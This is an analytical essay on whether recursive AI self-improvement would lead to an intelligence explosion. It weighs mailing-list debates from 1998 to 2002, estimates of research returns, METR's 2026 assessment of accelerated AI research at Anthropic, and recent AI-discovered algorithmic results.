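Yudkowsky illustrated why speed matters with the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It ran that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and without them the reaction would have died out. If all the neutrons had come promptly with the same multiplier, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same return thus produces growth more than a thousand times faster when the delay is short. In his explosive scenario, the AI therefore makes its early gains by rewriting software and taking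 over existing computers, so it does not have to wait for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns came from human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains had not become exponentially harder to find. He called this "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote. The argument counts against the most pessimistic curves, at least up to the human level. But different problems may be hard for natural selection and for engineers, and the fossil record provides no evidence about the disputed part of the curve, which lies above the human level.

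Yudkowsky's most useful proposal in the paper was that each side write down its curve for returns and state which historical observations would prove it wrong. Economists already had a way to do this for research in general.

### Ideas become harder to find

In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared growth in a range of industries, products and firms with the research effort behind it. They found that effort had risen while research productivity, the growth per unit of effort, had fallen. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad used this finding in the fullest recent version of Hanson's case. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and those that remain are deeper and warier.

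By his figures, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of semiconductor research dropped eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so Moore's Law continued only because the industry put in far more money and people.

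Thorstad expects research productivity to fall for an AI that studies AI, too. Machines may cope better than people with a growing body of knowledge, but he argues that the easy discoveries run out no matter who is doing the research. Even a small decline in productivity would compound into a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

He also asks how much growth an intelligence explosion requires. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes 20 years. An explosion would need faster growth than that, and the growth would have to last. He recalls a well-known 1960 model in which the world's population, whose growth was then accelerating, became infinite in 2026. United Nations projections now have it levelling off at around 11 billion.

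He also argues that large gains in computing have produced only modest gains in ability. Transistors on the best chips went from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about a 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power came with roughly linear gains in performance.

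That last comparison depends on the scale used. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Nobody knows which scale better reflects an AI's ability to do research, so the comparison doesn't show how fast a self-improvement loop would run.

Thorstad also suggests that AI algorithms may already be close to the best possible, but this now looks less likely. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

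His central point about productivity is sound, but it does not establish his conclusion. He acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, provided that the capacity to do the work grows faster than the work required. An AI that improves itself adds to that capacity. Whether progress speeds up depends on how fast productivity falls, which the returns parameter measures.

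### The returns parameter

The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Efficiency here means how much AI work a developer can get from a fixed amount of computing power. Doubling the total research effort to date makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, and about 1.6 times as efficient if r is 0.7.

Suppose AIs do all the research and the supply of computers stays fixed. To double efficiency once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each new doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so research also proceeds twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the rule:

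time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times the last one

At r = 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. In this model, the exponent p in the growth equation is 2 − 1/r, so p is above 1 exactly when r is. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Months for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
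|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 59 | 321 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 30 | 60 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 24 | 38 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 17 | 20 |

Progress that takes 27 years at r = 0.7 takes 20 months at r = 2. Even at r = 2, the first few doublings take up most of the time, so an observer would have more than a year of warning. The eleventh doubling would take less than six days, the speed that people on the lists had in mind, but only if researchers could design, train and test a new system within that time.

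Transistor counts doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or about 21 times in all. Research productivity fell eighteenfold over the same period, so the industry had to raise its research effort about eighteenfold, a little over four doublings, to keep up that pace. If the growth of yearly effort is used as a stand-in for the growth of cumulative effort, r is about 5. The semiconductor industry was therefore well above the threshold for an explosion, even though Thorstad uses it as a prime example of falling research productivity. No explosion occurred, because people did the research, and doubling the transistors on a chip did not double the number of engineers.

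### Estimates of r for AI software

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues gather most of the figures needed for a rough estimate of r. Staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year, and researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If computing accounts for the other two thirds of research effort, that effort roughly tripled each year.

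Estimates of software progress vary much more. They range from a 1.5-fold yearly gain for small models to a tenfold gain for the whole process of building a model, with a threefold gain commonly cited. With effort tripling each year, the lowest estimate gives r of about 0.4, the threefold estimate gives 1, and the highest gives 2.1, so this uncertainty alone could change the forecast from a fizzle to an explosion.

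Another method uses the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. It gives central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the plausible ranges also include values below 1. Counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from another. Language models, for instance, use a type of connection between layers that researchers developed for image recognition. Similarly, counting only the staff and computers of AI companies leaves out universities. University research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of r.

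The rule in the table also assumes that twice as many AI researchers produce twice as much research, which may be too generous if experiments need scarce computers. Suppose computing accounts for two thirds of research effort, so that doubling the number of researchers alone raises effort by only 26%. An explosion would then require r above 3, higher than any of the estimates above. A researcher at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, guessed in July that AI would double the overall pace of Anthropic's research once it made the company's researchers about 3.5 times as productive. That would put the threshold for r at about 1.8.

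The underlying model also has problems. Economists designed it for economies where research grows by a few percent a year, not for a workforce that grows a thousandfold in a few years. It sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. It also mostly treats improvements in AI quality as increases in the number of AIs. An infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would contribute little to research, while a somewhat smarter system might contribute a great deal. Estimates of r show that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky was obviously wrong, but they aren't reliable enough to determine which of them was right.

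### Measurements of the loop itself

Cunningham and colleagues also try to measure the whole feedback loop. They multiply the return to research by the effect of AI's capabilities on research effort and by the effect of more efficient software on those capabilities. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even when staff and computing stay fixed. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

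They calculate that the loop would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised AI research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps their work that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. This is about three fifths of that threshold, and they think the figure has been rising. Two of them, writing for METR, call the estimate "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. People's impressions of their own productivity are also a weak basis for an estimate that has to be right to within a factor of two.

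The product can fall as well as rise. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system that splits its computing equally between two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. Even if AI cut that algorithm's computing needs to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would come in a "growth spurt", then stop until AI could improve the other algorithm too. This pattern would be much like Yudkowsky's snaps and bottlenecks, though the bottlenecks might last for years.

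### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, computing, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

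METR's central estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the assessors were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they had also seen no strong diminishing returns so far.

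If METR is right, AI already contributes enough to change the pace of its own development, which no one could have shown in 1998 or 2008. This counts against the strongest form of the objection, that harder problems cancel out any gain from better researchers. But we can't infer r from a doubling of speed, because a company that suddenly gets twice as much research done will speed up at first at any value of r. We can estimate r later, from how fast research effort has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

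In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson, who has modelled intelligence explosions for years, concluded that the full automation of AI research was much closer than he had thought, but he only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that an explosion would follow. Better models had greatly increased useful research labour, and a shortage of computing had not yet cancelled the benefit, though it still might. Some of the gain also seemed to come from AI having become easier to improve, which would suggest higher returns.

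In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of comments begun that year, the blogger offered a different explanation after METR published its findings. OpenAI's models had also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company began training them to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, and then by about the same amount, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same method later. Each company had one jump, with fairly steady progress before and after it.

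Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Yet this explanation favours the doubters less than it first appears to. Davidson points out that anyone who gives AI less credit for the faster progress must give more to the research itself, and so should raise their estimate of the returns. A single method that doubles the pace of a whole field is also the kind of big win that Hanson thought rare. The explanations differ most in their predictions. If AI's help with research is the cause, Anthropic's progress should keep accelerating as its models improve, whereas if the cause is a late benefit from reasoning training, progress should settle at a new but steady rate.

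### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for METR, calculated that the logarithmic loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Researchers normally expect each further reduction in loss to require more computing than the last, so diminishing returns alone would have slowed the decline instead of speeding it up.

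Something other than self-improvement could explain the fall. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved its problems in early 2026, two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power took effect at about the same time. On this account, a line through the models shows a delay followed by catching up. The timing fits, and gw reasonably called this the leading explanation without claiming to know that it was true.

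A sevenfold change in loss also does not mean a sevenfold change in ability. Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. The broader capability indices show no matching break at OpenAI. On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use the extra text they produce while working on a problem (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

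Economists can't estimate r from the loss figures or the Anthropic assessment without a matching record of what went into the research. OpenAI and Anthropic were adding staff and computers throughout, so some of their progress would have happened without feedback from AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Economists could then estimate what would happen if staff and computing stopped growing. METR saw some of Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

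## Hard search problems and the lack of a measure of improvement

Hal Finney, usually an ally of Vinge, had doubts about machines that design ever better machines. In September 1998 he suggested that intelligence might be just a search through possible solutions, which clever people do somewhat more efficiently than others. Machines might then pass human genius and soon reach problems where the amount of searching required explodes. Ten times the computing power would bring "only a modest improvement in problem-solving ability". Finney also asked what the machines were supposed to get better at. Yudkowsky quoted the post at length in a reply of 12 September and answered it point by point.

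### What extra computing buys

If solving a problem means choosing a series of steps, with ten options at each, there are 100 possible series of two steps and ten billion of ten. A machine that can check ten billion series can therefore look ten steps ahead. Ten times the computing power would let it look eleven steps ahead, and a thousand times would let it look thirteen, which is the modest improvement Finney described.

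A good heuristic, or rule of thumb for ignoring unpromising options, changes the result a great deal.

| Options left at each step | Steps ahead when checking ten billion possibilities | Further steps from ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 21.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 33.2 | 3.3 |

Extra computing adds steps to a search, whereas a better heuristic multiplies the number of steps, so later computing adds more steps too. This supports Yudkowsky's argument, because he expected the self-improvement loop to run through software first. But the cost of the search still grows exponentially, so a better heuristic only delays the explosion Finney described. A heuristic can also discard the right answer. And the AI has to find the heuristics, which brings back the problem of falling research productivity.

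A standard example is 3-SAT, in which the task is to make each variable in a logical formula true or false so that all the formula's conditions hold. Each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination of n variables takes up to 2^n attempts. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that a method published in 1985 replaces the 2 with the golden ratio, about 1.618. If we ignore how long each attempt takes, a trillion attempts are enough for about 40 variables by brute force and 57 by the 1985 method.

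### Quantum computers

Yudkowsky replied that quantum computing should, at least in theory, handle exponential search. He thought the real question was whether there would be anything interesting to search for.

No known quantum algorithm does what he hoped. In 1996 Lov Grover had found a quantum algorithm that searches N possibilities in about √N steps, and other theorists soon proved that no quantum algorithm can do better when it can only check whether a given guess is right. With ten options at each step, a quantum computer could search about twenty steps ahead in ten billion operations, while an ordinary computer could search ten. Ten times as many operations would let the quantum computer search two more steps. An ordinary computer could match it with the same number of operations by using a heuristic that cut the options at each step to about three.

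Quantum computers can do far better on some problems with special structure, such as factoring large numbers, but not on search in general. Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, says at the top of his blog that these machines won't instantly solve hard problems by trying every solution in parallel. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) also describes an AI-found result that nearly settles how large the quantum advantage can be for one broad class of yes-or-no problems. The largest possible advantage, measured by how often an algorithm has to consult its input, is about a fourth power. Even that would only multiply the number of steps in the example by four.

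### Whether hard problems limit an AI

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, later used complexity to argue directly against a hard takeoff. He supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself, because twice the work yields only √2 (about 1.4) times the intelligence.

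The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could do better than 70% just by copying itself. Naam also held the amount of computing fixed, although an AI could work for longer or obtain more machines. Letting it work for longer changes Naam's result. If reaching intelligence I takes I² units of work in total, and the AI works at a rate proportional to I, its intelligence rises by the same amount every year. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so Naam was right that such a loop does not explode, but it does not stall at 70%. This growth corresponds to a returns parameter of one half, near the bottom of the range of estimates for AI software.

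Gwern argues more broadly that complexity theory usually describes the worst case, for an exact answer, as problems become very large. An AI rarely has to meet all three conditions. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, the worst cases are impractical to solve, yet people have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1.9 million cities, they had found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible length by 2007. Gwern also cites a planning program that translated one of its tasks into a logical formula with almost 20 million variables and found a solution in under 15 seconds, not counting the time for the translation.

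Other problems are harder. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the theory blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. But people face the same limit, and an AI doesn't need to solve the hardest cases to outperform them.

A modest gain in problem-solving could also be decisive against a rival. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, as rated in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. The ratings imply that Komodo would score 94% in single games, and if we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. This is a strong reply to the view that hard problems would keep AI harmless, but a weaker reply to Finney, because a machine that wins nearly every match may still have taken years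 to become that good.

### Better at what?

Finney's other objection was that designers need an objective way to tell which of two designs is better, because the improvement is meaningless if each machine is only better at designing the next one. He thought IQ tests would work until the machines became too clever for them. The machines would then have to write their own tests, and Finney asked how anyone could judge an intelligence greater than their own. A machine could check that its successor solved familiar problems faster, but more intelligent people also understand things that others can't grasp at all.

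The choice of test would affect the kind of machine produced. Finney mentioned the Browns, aliens in Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's fiction who are brilliant engineers but otherwise rather limited. They might fail an IQ test and still be ideal for designing AIs. He also worried that goals might drift from one generation to the next, until some machine developed a hobby and directed its successors' talents towards the superhuman equivalent of inventing anagrams.

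Yudkowsky answered that a seed AI would redesign itself one module at a time rather than design a whole new mind at each step. A module is much easier to test than a mind. The tests could measure speed, search depth or performance on toy problems, or check whether a new chess module could beat Deep Blue. The AI's overall ability would be its skill at redesigning modules, so the standard of improvement would rest on simple measurements and would not be circular. If the AI specialised too far, it could undo its changes. Programmers would keep it from changing its goals, at least at first.

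This works for parts that have a clear job and don't depend much on one another. A faster search routine that returns the same answers is an improvement. But improving the parts doesn't always improve the whole, and an AI can undo a bad change only if it notices that the change was bad. Yudkowsky had also conceded the problem for systems that programmers train instead of designing, since these don't divide cleanly into modules. He quoted his own *Coding a Transhuman AI*, where he had warned that measuring such a system's efficiency at improving itself "leads to circular logic". Today's leading models are trained systems, so Finney's objection applies better to them than to the AI Yudkowsky had in mind. METR's estimate for Anthropic, for example, covers only well-specified tasks, where success is easy to score.

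In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter proposed a general standard. He and Shane Legg had defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. He distinguished this from speed. If a simulated world and everyone in it ran a thousand times faster, an outsider would see an explosion of activity, but the inhabitants would notice nothing. Hutter's measure also has a maximum, which an idealised agent called AIXI reaches, so intelligence in this sense can't grow forever. But AIXI would need unlimited computing power, and the maximum can't be used to predict how far above human ability a real machine would level off, or how soon.

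### Szegedy's demand for proof

Christian Szegedy raised a related problem on SL4 on 27 February 2002, after Goertzel had proposed his three grades of self-modification and said that someone could define them mathematically. Szegedy doubted it, arguing that nearly every reasonably complex system can run any program, given enough time and memory, so a brain that rebuilds its own neurons can differ from a fixed brain only in efficiency, not in what it can compute.

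To show such a difference, Goertzel would have to describe the relevant tasks exactly, choose a measure of efficiency, and prove that one kind of system needs more time than another. The last step requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no method can do the task in fewer than a certain number of operations. Szegedy called this "almost impossible" for most systems and tasks. He said he was no real expert in complexity theory but expected he would have heard if anyone had done it.

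Efficiency matters more in practice than this may suggest. If one system is a million times slower than another, it needs about 2,700 years to do what the other does in a day. Engineers also don't need a lower bound to choose between two programs, because they can run both and compare the results. But the demand was reasonable for a claim about where self-improvement must lead, and Matt Mahoney later made a similar demand when he asked for a model of the process. The demand applied to the doubters too. Anyone who said that self-improvement had to stall was claiming a lower bound on the work of designing a better mind, and nobody had one.

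### The algorithms of 2026

Multiplication shows how unreliable beliefs about such limits can be. Until 1960, mathematicians thought the method taught in schools was about as fast as possible. That method needs four small products to multiply 12 by 34: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Anatoly Karatsuba found a method that needs only three, which Scientific American explains with the same numbers. His method computes 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting 3 and 8 from 21 leaves 10, the sum of the other two products. Applying the method repeatedly to numbers of 1,024 digits reduces the single-digit multiplications from about a million to about 59,000.

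In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that n-digit numbers could be multiplied in about n log n steps. Harvey and van der Hoeven proved this in 2021 in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, and most experts thought that nobody could go lower. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-found algorithm that does go lower, by replacing log n with log n raised to a power just below 1 (1 − 2^-182 in the original paper). In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) still called the theoretical gap enormous, because for large enough numbers it exceeds all the improvements that experts had made since 1971.

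The same release improved on the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and had also taken n log n steps since the 1960s. Cook (2026) reports in *Faster Fourier Transform* that the new method lowers the power of log n from 1 by 10^-13. For a million samples, the standard method takes roughly 20 million operations, and the formula implies a saving of less than a hundred-thousandth of one operation.

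Seven weeks later OpenAI proved that the minimum number of operations for the transform is about n√(log n) in the usual model of circuits that only add and scale numbers. The saving was substantial, but Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, calculates that it could speed up a transform of a million samples at most four- or fivefold, before counting costs that the model leaves out. The proof also supplied the kind of lower bound that Szegedy had thought almost out of reach. Since the 1970s, theorists had been trying to show that even one specific calculation of this type needs a number of gates that grows faster than n.

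Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that on the same day OpenAI claimed to have proved that the minimum number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as n^(9/4). This would rule out the old hope of getting close to n². Running a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication, so the result would limit one part of an AI's own machinery. With n at 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, the minimum would be about a billion operations, ten times what optimists had hoped for.

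The result closest to Finney's argument is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many theorists had assumed and which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI also published a refutation, but Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

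General search may still be hard in the sense Finney meant. If P ≠ NP, no method can solve every problem of this kind in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, but no one has proved that P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% when AI proved a related hardness conjecture.

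These discoveries weaken any argument that a limit must be real because generations of experts have failed to beat it. They also count against Finney's guess that machines would reach a limit soon after passing human genius, at least in mathematics, where finding a proof is a search. But they give little support to the idea of a takeoff in days. Some of the most impressive algorithmic discoveries would save almost no computing today, and AI has now proved how little room remains for improving algorithms for the Fourier transform and matrix multiplication.

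Limits on particular calculations need not limit AI research as a whole, though. Developers can also save computing by changing what they compute. A lower bound on the number of steps needed to multiply two matrices, for example, doesn't rule out an AI design that needs fewer matrix multiplications.

The discoveries also partly answer Finney's question about judging a greater intelligence. After two weeks of hard work, Harvey understood only a small part of the multiplication paper, and he relied on another AI, Claude Fable 5.1, to explain it. But a simple program can verify a proof written in the proof-checking language Lean, however clever its author was, and people need only check that the stated theorem means what they think it means. A seed AI could use the same method to confirm that a faster routine gives the same answers as the old one, but no such checker exists for whether a new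 design has better judgement.

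## Software that grows harder to improve

An AI that finds a good change to its own program still has to make it work with everything else the program does. In December 1998, Billy Brown told the Extropians list that its earlier debates on the Singularity had overlooked this sort of difficulty. He argued that everything in a technology tends to become more complex as the technology advances, so each further improvement takes more work.

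One of Brown's examples was the processor, since each new design had taken far more human effort than the one before. He estimated that a pound of material built atom by atom would require about 10^22 design decisions, far too many for human engineers. He concluded that advanced nanotechnology would have to wait for automated engineering or smarter engineers, and that the Singularity would probably start slowly. Sudden jumps might come, but progress would level off after each one until hardware and other technologies caught up.

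### Brown's formula

Hanson answered that people had already considered similar issues, and quoted his own comment on Vinge. Brown replied on 15 December that his argument was different. If an AI raises its IQ by 1%, he said, nobody can tell from that how hard the next 1% will be. It might be 10% harder, or no harder at all. But he argued that an AI that keeps improving one narrow ability will eventually get stuck, because its other abilities can't cope with the more complicated design.

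Much of the difficulty in improving software comes from parts that depend on one another. Ten parts can interact in 45 pairs and a hundred parts in 4,950, so a program with ten times as many parts may have over a hundred times as many places where a change can go wrong. Good programmers limit these interactions by keeping the parts separate, and Yudkowsky relied on the same method in proposing that a seed AI should redesign itself one module at a time.

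Brown did not think that rising difficulty had to win. He offered a rough formula:

progress per unit of time = (R × P × I) ÷ (T × C)

Here, R is the resources available to each researcher, P is the number of researchers, and I is their average intelligence. T is the current level of technology, and C is the time and effort that researchers need to communicate. The T in the denominator represents Brown's principle of rising work.

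Hanson repeated that economic trends showed no acceleration, and suggested a proper mathematical model. Brown thought a detailed model impractical because most of the quantities are hard to reduce to numbers. He assumed they changed geometrically, and took the last 500 years to suggest that the top line grows faster than the bottom one. With human intelligence unchanged, he expected a century or two of gradually accelerating progress. Once people could raise intelligence too, he expected the pace to explode within a few dozen rounds of feedback.

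If progress means a rise in T, Brown's formula becomes a version of Ord's growth equation. The exponent p then depends on which other quantities rise with technology.

| What rises in proportion to technology | Exponent p | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 4 times |
| Intelligence | 0 | 2 times |
| Intelligence and resources | 1 | The same |
| Intelligence, resources and number of researchers | 2 | Half |

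The bottom row makes sense if the researchers are AIs, because better computers can run more of them. Work gets harder in every row, yet progress slows in some rows and explodes in another. Brown's principle is therefore compatible with a fast takeoff. His case for a slow one depended more on having to wait for other technologies.

### Evolution instead of design

Brown had assumed that somebody must make all the design decisions. Three days later, Leitl (1998) disagreed in *Challenge of Design Complexity*, pointing out that living things are far more complex and robust than anything people have built, and nobody designed them. Leitl thought engineers could use evolution's method, and that some already did.

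He had in mind genetic algorithms, which vary a set of designs at random, test them and breed from the best. He imagined a simulator that could run one generation of a few thousand designs every second, or about 30 million generations a year. The winning designs would probably look like "fractal polymer shrubbery", and even a trained observer would struggle to understand them. He also thought an engineer could search for one good rule, build it into a simple cell and repeat the cell throughout a computer, instead of making a separate decision for every atom.

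This is a good answer to the worry that designs will become too complex to understand, because evolution doesn't require anyone to understand them. But it replaces the engineers' work with a lot of computing, and somebody still has to supply an accurate simulator and a test of which design is better. Most random changes to an ordinary program also break it. Leitl acknowledged in a later post that growing programs this way would require an extra layer of software to protect them from the processor, which was "allergic to mutation". That layer could easily make them a hundred times slower.

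### The flattest curve

On 26 January 2002 Samantha Atkins wrote to the list that software had the flattest curve of all those that mattered for the Singularity, both in real advances and in the production of good tools. Atkins expected software to be the most significant technological bottleneck. Leitl agreed that it was a bottleneck but warned against taking hardware for granted. He wanted dramatic changes in both, with genetic algorithms and neural networks on the software side.

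*The Dazzle Effect* (Hixson 2001) had reached a similar conclusion from computer prices. Hixson recalled an estimate that a seed AI would need at least 32 processors running at 2 gigahertz, and calculated that about $10,000 would soon buy twice that. He wrote that software was still "the sticky point" unless someone had an intelligent program that could write code.

A seed AI would fall under that exception. The slow progress of human programmers was good evidence that people would take a long time to build the first one, but much weaker evidence about how fast it would improve once it was doing the programming itself.

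Some of the slowness also came from caution. One member of SL4 argued in February 2002 that programmers could make most software ten times better without much specialist knowledge, but usually left it alone because they knew how it behaved and did not want to risk breaking it, or to have to prove that they hadn't. An AI that could check its changes with little effort would therefore have many easy gains available. Self-modification is riskier, though, because a bad change may also damage the program's ability to detect the mistake. Goertzel planned a cautious start for his new system, Novamente, which would at first rewrite only its "schema" (programs in a higher-level language that controlled how it thought) and leave its underlying source code alone.

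### Code or language first?

Yudkowsky's remedy for the complexity of software was the "codic cortex", the built-in sense for code that he had proposed in 1998. He thought it would let an AI watch large stretches of a program as they ran, which would make any errors very easy to find. He also thought the AI would not need a programming language, just as a person does not need conscious geometry to picture a box. In 2000 another member of the Extropians list objected to the suggestion that a code cortex was the one simple thing AI needed. The member wrote that Yudkowsky had, if anything, found many hard things that somebody would have to do.

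On SL4 in June 2002, in a thread that began as "How hard a Singularity?", Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about what an AI would learn first. Goertzel expected it to understand human knowledge well before it could drastically rewrite its own source code, because he thought intelligent self-modification was harder than mastering human language. Yudkowsky found this "extremely odd". He argued that source code is far more accessible to an AI than human language is. The AI can experiment with code and gather experience quickly, he wrote, and it can find its own solutions, using its own concepts, without having to know about an outside world that it can't see into.

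Goertzel replied that most people can't write code because it involves very complex inferences, while conversation takes broad knowledge but mostly simple thinking. People rarely say, for example, that every man has a dog to which every girl gives a special pet name. A listener has to work out whether the dog differs from man to man and whether the name differs from girl to girl. Goertzel said programmers deal with similar constructions all the time.

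Goertzel also thought that people learn to program largely by reading other people's code and working with experienced programmers. Without those examples, each learner would have to invent every useful way of thinking about a problem, and learning would take much longer. He thought an AI could likewise absorb patterns of thought by solving problems with humans, as mathematics students learn to find proofs by reading them. Yudkowsky predicted that nothing would happen unless Goertzel knew in advance how this learning would work. Goertzel said he had a fairly detailed idea.

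They agreed that the order would affect the speed of a takeoff. Goertzel wrote that if Yudkowsky's approach produced the first seed AI, the gap between human-level and vastly superhuman intelligence would be smaller. An AI that mastered code first would already be good at redesigning itself when it reached human-level general intelligence, so it might pass that level quickly. An AI that mastered language first could spend years at roughly human level while it was still bad at changing itself. People would have time to talk to it, teach it and prepare for what came next. Goertzel also thought Yudkowsky's approach was very unlikely to produce a seed AI in the foreseeable future.

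### Hall's complexity barrier

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who also wrote about nanotechnology, looked for a threshold between limited and unlimited self-improvement. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) traced the problem to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose search for machines that could get past a "complexity barrier" had led him to study self-reproduction. Living cells routinely make complete copies of themselves, which no factory could do. Hall suggested that a mind might have a similar ability to build new concepts and so keep extending itself.

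Human-level ability might not be enough for runaway self-improvement, because a machine that can design its equal can't necessarily design its superior. Hall noted that chimpanzees learn but will never build even a chimp-level AI. Individual humans don't go through runaway self-improvement either. Any useful learner also needs a bias towards some kinds of answer. A strong bias makes learning faster but narrower, and can trap the learner in a set of ideas that it can't improve by small steps.

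Hall's evidence on Leitl's proposal was mixed. Genetic programming, which evolves programs, had hit a ceiling because the number of possibilities to search grew too quickly as programs became more complex. By the same reasoning, natural evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall inferred that evolution uses some technique that keeps narrowing the search as complexity grows, and that programmers might be able to adapt it once someone discovered it.

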